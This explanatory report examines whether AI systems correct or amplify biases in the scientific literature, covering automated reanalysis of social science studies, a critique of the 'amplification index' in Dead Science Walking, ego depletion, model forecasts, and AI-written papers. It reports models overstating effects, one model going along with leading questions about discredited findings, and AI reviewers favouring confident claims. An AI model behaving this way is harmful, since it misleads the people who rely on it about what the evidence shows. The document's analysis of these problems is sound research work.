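AI can also check a finding by reanalysing the original data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 social science studies. For some studies, the data came from a replication because the original data weren't available. The model wrote and ran its own statistical code to test one claim from each paper, and did this five times.

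It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 80% of them, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an open model, matched the original conclusions at similar rates, and their effect sizes were somewhat closer to the published ones.

For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare Claude with human analysts who had worked on the same data.

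| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original paper | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 65% | 66% |

Claude's closer agreement with the published results doesn't make it the better analyst, because the human analysts were free to choose any reasonable method, partly to find out whether other methods gave other answers. Claude's effect sizes were moderately correlated with the published ones (0.46) but hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11). Claude may have stayed close to the paper's method or been influenced by its results. If so, an automated check would tend to approve findings that depend on one particular method.

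To check whether the model was copying or recalling results, Holtdirk and colleagues told it not to reuse statistics from the paper and separately asked it to state each effect size without seeing the data. They found no sign of direct copying, and the main results were largely the same after allowing for studies whose effect sizes it might have memorized. Giving the model only the abstract also made little difference, but an abstract still contains the paper's conclusion.

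Even a reanalysis that reproduces a result exactly can't show that the finding will replicate. If a treatment does nothing and a trial is significant by luck, anyone who analyses its data in the same way will get the same significant result. The Center for Open Science reports that the measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related to one another. A chatbot should therefore be only slightly more confident in a finding when the reported numbers can be reproduced. A failed reanalysis may be more useful, since it can reveal a coding error or a result that depends on an unusual choice in the analysis.

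The method also needs data that most papers don't provide. In SCORE, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. In medicine the data can be even harder to get, as with the highly cited company trials described earlier.

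## Whether AI systems amplify errors in the literature

Most papers come without their data, so an AI system usually has to decide how much to trust the published result. *Dead Science Walking* argues that AI systems will tend to exaggerate what the literature reports. Its main concern is "AI scientists", systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments, write papers and review them. Human researchers take months or decades to correct a false finding, and in that time an AI scientist could build thousands of hypotheses on it.

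### The null result gap

The argument starts with a measure that the paper calls the null result gap:

gap = (share of published hypotheses presented as positive) − (share of published hypotheses that are true).

For psychology, the paper assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful and that the true share is 36%, a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from the project that repeated 100 psychology studies, as does the 39% given earlier, which uses a different measure. The paper's rougher estimates of the gap in other fields are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

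SCORE is larger and more recent. All of its 274 claims were positive and 55% of them replicated, so the gap is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The gap ranges from 0.25 to 0.71 across the 13 measures of replication success, which weight each paper equally.

All these figures treat a claim that failed to replicate as false, which *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* warns against. If replications succeeded for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a success rate of 55% would mean that about 67% of the claims were true, and the gap would be 0.33.

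### The amplification index

*Dead Science Walking* then multiplies three numbers, one for each stage at which an AI scientist might favour positive results.

| Stage | Suggested bias | Multiplier | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches match supportive papers best | 1.4 | Journals publish strong results more often than null ones, and abstracts often omit null results |
| Generation | Summaries make mixed evidence sound clear | 1.3 | Models' summaries often broaden a study's claims |
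| Evaluation | AI reviewers reward fluent, confident claims | 1.2 | AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and the one they read first |

The amplification index is the product of the three multipliers, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18. Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. The paper calls them first-order estimates and notes that smaller ones also compound, with 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 giving 1.52. The index can't show a system correcting the literature, even if it does, because the paper's definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1.

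The evidence for the multipliers also supports them poorly. Selective publication is already part of the null result gap, so using it again to justify the retrieval multiplier counts it twice. An AI judge with a bias toward the first answer will favour positive results only if they come first.

The paper defines the index without the gap but then multiplies the two, which gives 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22, and calls this a "saturated regime". The gap can't grow that large. If 36% of hypotheses are true and a system presents every one as positive, the gap is 0.64, only 1.14 times the original 0.56.

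Applying the index to odds avoids this problem. A literature that is 92% positive has odds of 11.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%, and the gap grows from 0.56 to 0.60. So even if the multipliers were right, an AI scientist could make psychology look only slightly more successful than its journals already do. In a field where half of the published results are positive, the same index would raise the positive share to 69%.

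The paper suggests that the real amplification may be larger, because a biased search makes a biased summary more likely. The amplification could also be smaller, because a search that returns only positive studies leaves no null results for the summary to omit.

### Ego depletion

The paper's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control on one task leaves a person with less of it for the next. According to Discover, a 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* reports that a later project with 24 laboratories and more than 2,100 participants failed to reproduce the effect. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* reports a nonsignificant effect of 0.06 in a subsequent test of 3,531 people at another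 36 laboratories. The data from that test were four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of a modest effect centred on 0.30.

*Dead Science Walking* imagines someone asking an AI scientist in 2026 for ways to improve self-control. If the system's search returned only the older papers, it would see many experiments and reviews that agreed with one another. It could then propose "AI-optimised ego-depletion interventions", and an automated reviewer could approve them for their novelty and well-supported citations. Every citation would be real, and the mistake would come entirely from the replications the search missed.

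In this hypothetical case, a search for "ego depletion" would probably find the replications because they are famous, but a search for "ways to improve self-control" might not.

An early model made this kind of mistake from memory. *Truth Forest* (2023) describes a test in which researchers asked LLaMA 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, which psychological law Baumeister's experiments on ego depletion had established. The model named "the law of psychological ego depletion". It also said that Amy Cuddy's power pose experiments had established a fundamental principle. Both questions assumed that the experiments had established something, so the model may have been going along with the wording. When the researchers adjusted the model as it ran, without retraining it, it denied that either set of experiments had established anything. But when asked about a famous priming study, the adjusted model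 made an irrelevant remark about human traits. LLaMA 2-Chat is also too old for its answers to show how current chatbots would respond.

A chatbot could fairly say that large replications of ego depletion have found little or no effect and that some of the theory's supporters dispute them, rather than simply calling the theory false. Baumeister and Vohs, two of its pioneers, called the 24-laboratory project a "misguided effort". *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* argues that the project mostly failed to deplete anyone's self-control, and that a reanalysis found the predicted effect to the limited extent that the project succeeded. Reanalyses of this kind can easily produce false positives, because researchers choose them after seeing the result. The 36-laboratory study used two procedures to deplete self-control and still found no significant effect.

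### Evidence for exaggeration and for caution

AI could plausibly correct more errors in the literature than it amplifies. Models learn from critiques and failed replications as well as from the original papers, and they can compare far more studies than a person could read. They can also rerun analyses, as Holtdirk and colleagues showed.

The best evidence of exaggeration comes from predictions of social science experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects, and used GPT-4 to simulate how participants would respond. The predicted effects were systematically too large, although they correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained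 high for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff.

Publication bias in the training data could explain this, but so could the method, because simulated participants may vary less than real people, which makes differences between groups look bigger. Saynova and colleagues saw this at low temperatures. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites earlier research in which models produced significant results where the original human studies had found none. None of this shows amplification, because the published averages for the same effects might have been just as inflated.

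In the test by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol underestimated the chance that biological hypotheses would be supported. This may be because half the hypotheses in the test were supported, a higher share than in real research.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine learning programs. Models, sometimes the same ones making the predictions, had written the proposals, with instructions to improve the score in half of the cases and worsen it in the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. The researchers found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas.

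They also report that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When a change moved the score by 2 standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. That sounds like excessive caution, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show this pattern, because some large changes are impossible to foresee. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how much the score really changes for each unit of predicted change. This follows from two of the study's figures, the share of variance explained (0.49) and the slope of predictions against outcomes (0.61):

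0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

Each extra unit of predicted change came with only about 0.8 units of real change, so a user who accepted the forecasts without adjustment would expect slightly too much change. For the other four models, the figure was about 0.6 to 0.7.

### AI-written papers in the record

Exaggeration would matter more if it accumulated. An AI system could overstate a finding in a new paper, and later systems could retrieve or learn from that paper. If they repeat the claim in further papers, it may seem to have been confirmed several times although nobody has run a new experiment. *Dead Science Walking* calls this replication laundering. A journal article has cited a fake preprint about an invented disease, bixonimania, as if the disease were real.

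AI is helping to produce more papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, a large preprint server, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice with AI tools should be.

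An increase in the number of papers doesn't have to lower their quality. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, argues that work done with AI is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the results. She also argues that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators can spare.

Fabricated references are clearer evidence of a problem. According to ChatAI, a *Lancet* study of 2.5 million biomedical papers found that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold but remained below 0.4%. A fabricated reference makes a claim look better supported than it is, but the claim may still be true.

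AI agents can also write papers that fail to answer their own questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting manuscripts. One recurring fault was poor judgement of what makes research publishable.

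Those authors had worked on the same questions, which ordinary peer reviewers often haven't. Some reviewers may also leave the reviewing to a model. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company, that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

How much the exaggeration could grow depends on how much new human research is published. Suppose 90% of published results are positive, and AI systems multiply the odds of a positive result by 1.5 each time they write new papers from the latest literature. In human researchers' papers, the share of positive results stays at 90%.

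| Round of new papers | Share positive if AI writes all of them | Share positive if AI writes half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 92.4% |

When half of the papers still come from human research, the share levels off at about 92%. If AI systems corrected the literature (a factor below 1), the same loop would reduce the bias. Whether a paper reports a real experiment also matters more than who writes it. An AI-written report of a new trial would improve the record if it were published regardless of the result.

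### Model collapse

*Dead Science Walking* compares this loop to model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When developers train each new model on the previous model's output, rare material from the original data gradually disappears.

This can happen even if every model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly. Suppose one in 100 passages about a treatment mentions a failed replication, and a model generates 200 new passages. There is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of them mentions it. A model trained only on those 200 passages would have no information about the failed replication, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Even if some of the 200 passages do mention it, the next model's output might not.

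Model collapse is mainly a danger when AI text replaces the original data. If developers keep the older human-written papers and add reports of new experiments, the failed replication stays in the corpus, although repetitions of the original claim may heavily outnumber it. Publication bias removes null results in particular, and model collapse could remove more of them because it loses rare results by chance.

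One safeguard is to track which texts came from AI. *Dead Science Walking* proposes that journals and conferences require a "training corpus card" for AI-assisted research. The card would state what share of the evidence was null or negative, whether anyone had filtered out retracted papers, and whether the system could retrieve AI-generated reports. In the paper's example, the system can't retrieve such reports until a person has audited them.

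### Publishing failures

Lee argues that researchers once had a practical reason to leave failures unpublished, since finding a record of someone else's failure could take longer than repeating the experiment. Language models change this because they can search quickly. Suppose an experiment takes 200 hours and there is a 5% chance that someone has already recorded its failure. A search that would find any such record saves 10 hours on average, which is easily worth a few minutes of a model's time but not a week of reading.

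The scientific literature can leave out many negative results. Lee cites a review of 82 articles about using machine learning to solve equations that describe how fluids behave. Researchers claimed to beat standard methods in 93% of the articles, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse.

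*Dead Science Walking* proposes databases of null results and failed replications in a standard, machine-readable format. Each entry would give the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size and confidence interval, with a link to any registered plan. A few such records would do little to rebalance a training corpus, so they would probably be most useful for retrieval, if search systems were designed to look for them.

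Writing up a failure is worthwhile if it takes 20 hours, could save another team 200, and has more than a one in ten chance of preventing a repeat. But the benefit goes to other teams, perhaps competitors, and hiring committees give little credit for reporting failures. Lee doesn't claim to have solved this and concedes that "A failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing." Even trial registers that companies and universities must by law use are missing many results.

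Poor records could also do harm. An AI scientist might abandon a good idea because one small, badly run test failed. Lee therefore wants each field to set its own quality standard. He says his argument still needs testing, since nobody has shown that a database like this improves a model's judgement.

### Measuring amplification

A direct test would compare three numbers for the same question: the effect a model states (*M*), the average in published studies (*P*), and the effect in a complete set of data (*C*). The model's error relative to the literature's is then

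(*M* − *C*) / (*P* − *C*).

One example is research on whether babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with infants. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* that a meta-analysis of 34 published studies found an effect of 0.67 standard deviations. A preregistered project with 2,329 infants across 67 laboratories found an effect of 0.35.

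| Effect the model states | Relative error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.4 | Amplifies the literature's error |
| 0.67 | 1.0 | Inherits it |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | Corrects most of it |
| 0.35 | 0 | Corrects all of it |
| 0.20 | −0.5 | Overcorrects |

Researchers would need many such questions, because the ratio is unstable when the literature is nearly right. For the older antidepressants, the published effect was 0.41 and the FDA's figure was 0.31, so a change of 0.05 in the model's answer would move the ratio by 0.5. Adding up the errors across all the questions before dividing would give a more stable result.

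Suitable material already exists. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered replication in several laboratories. The average effect in the meta-analysis was significantly larger than in the replication for 12 topics, and nearly three times as large across all 15. Publication bias may not explain the whole difference, because the replications often used different procedures or participants from the published studies. The FDA comparison largely avoids this problem, because the FDA's files and the journal articles describe many of the same trials.

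The test should also distinguish recalling a particular result from discounting published results in general. A model trained on text about the infant speech project could repeat 0.35, which would help a user but wouldn't show that it discounts other published results. Researchers could ask each question first without sources, then with only the published studies in the prompt, and then with web search. Some questions should concern replications that nobody has published yet. Others should concern topics on which the published and complete data agree, so that a model can't do well by lowering its estimate of every effect.

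Statistical corrections for publication bias would provide a benchmark for AI models. Three standard corrections did little to bring the 15 meta-analyses closer to the replications, perhaps because each has to estimate the severity of the bias from a small set of published studies. Li and colleagues' formula, which an AI model would have to outperform to add much, instead assumes a severity based on evidence from many meta-analyses. Its predictions were less prone to overestimating effects, though in one of their two infant projects the real results still fell outside the forecast ranges too often.

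As a simpler check within his proposed test on completed clinical trials, Lee would have models estimate each trial's chance of success from the information available at the start. He expects them to be too optimistic about the trials that failed. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give some of those trials a high chance, so the average forecast should be compared with the success rate of all the trials. The models may also have memorized some of the results. Lee also suggests checking whether models make larger errors in medical fields with more publication bias, which would be evidence that the bias causes the errors.

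Researchers could measure each stage of an AI scientist separately. They could give the system a collection of 450 positive studies and 50 null ones, so that the odds of a positive result are 9 to 1. If its searches returned 93 positive studies for every 7 null ones, the odds would rise to about 13 to 1, and the retrieval multiplier would be about 1.5. If its summaries then gave equal space to both kinds of result, the generation multiplier would be well below 1, which the definition in *Dead Science Walking* does not allow.
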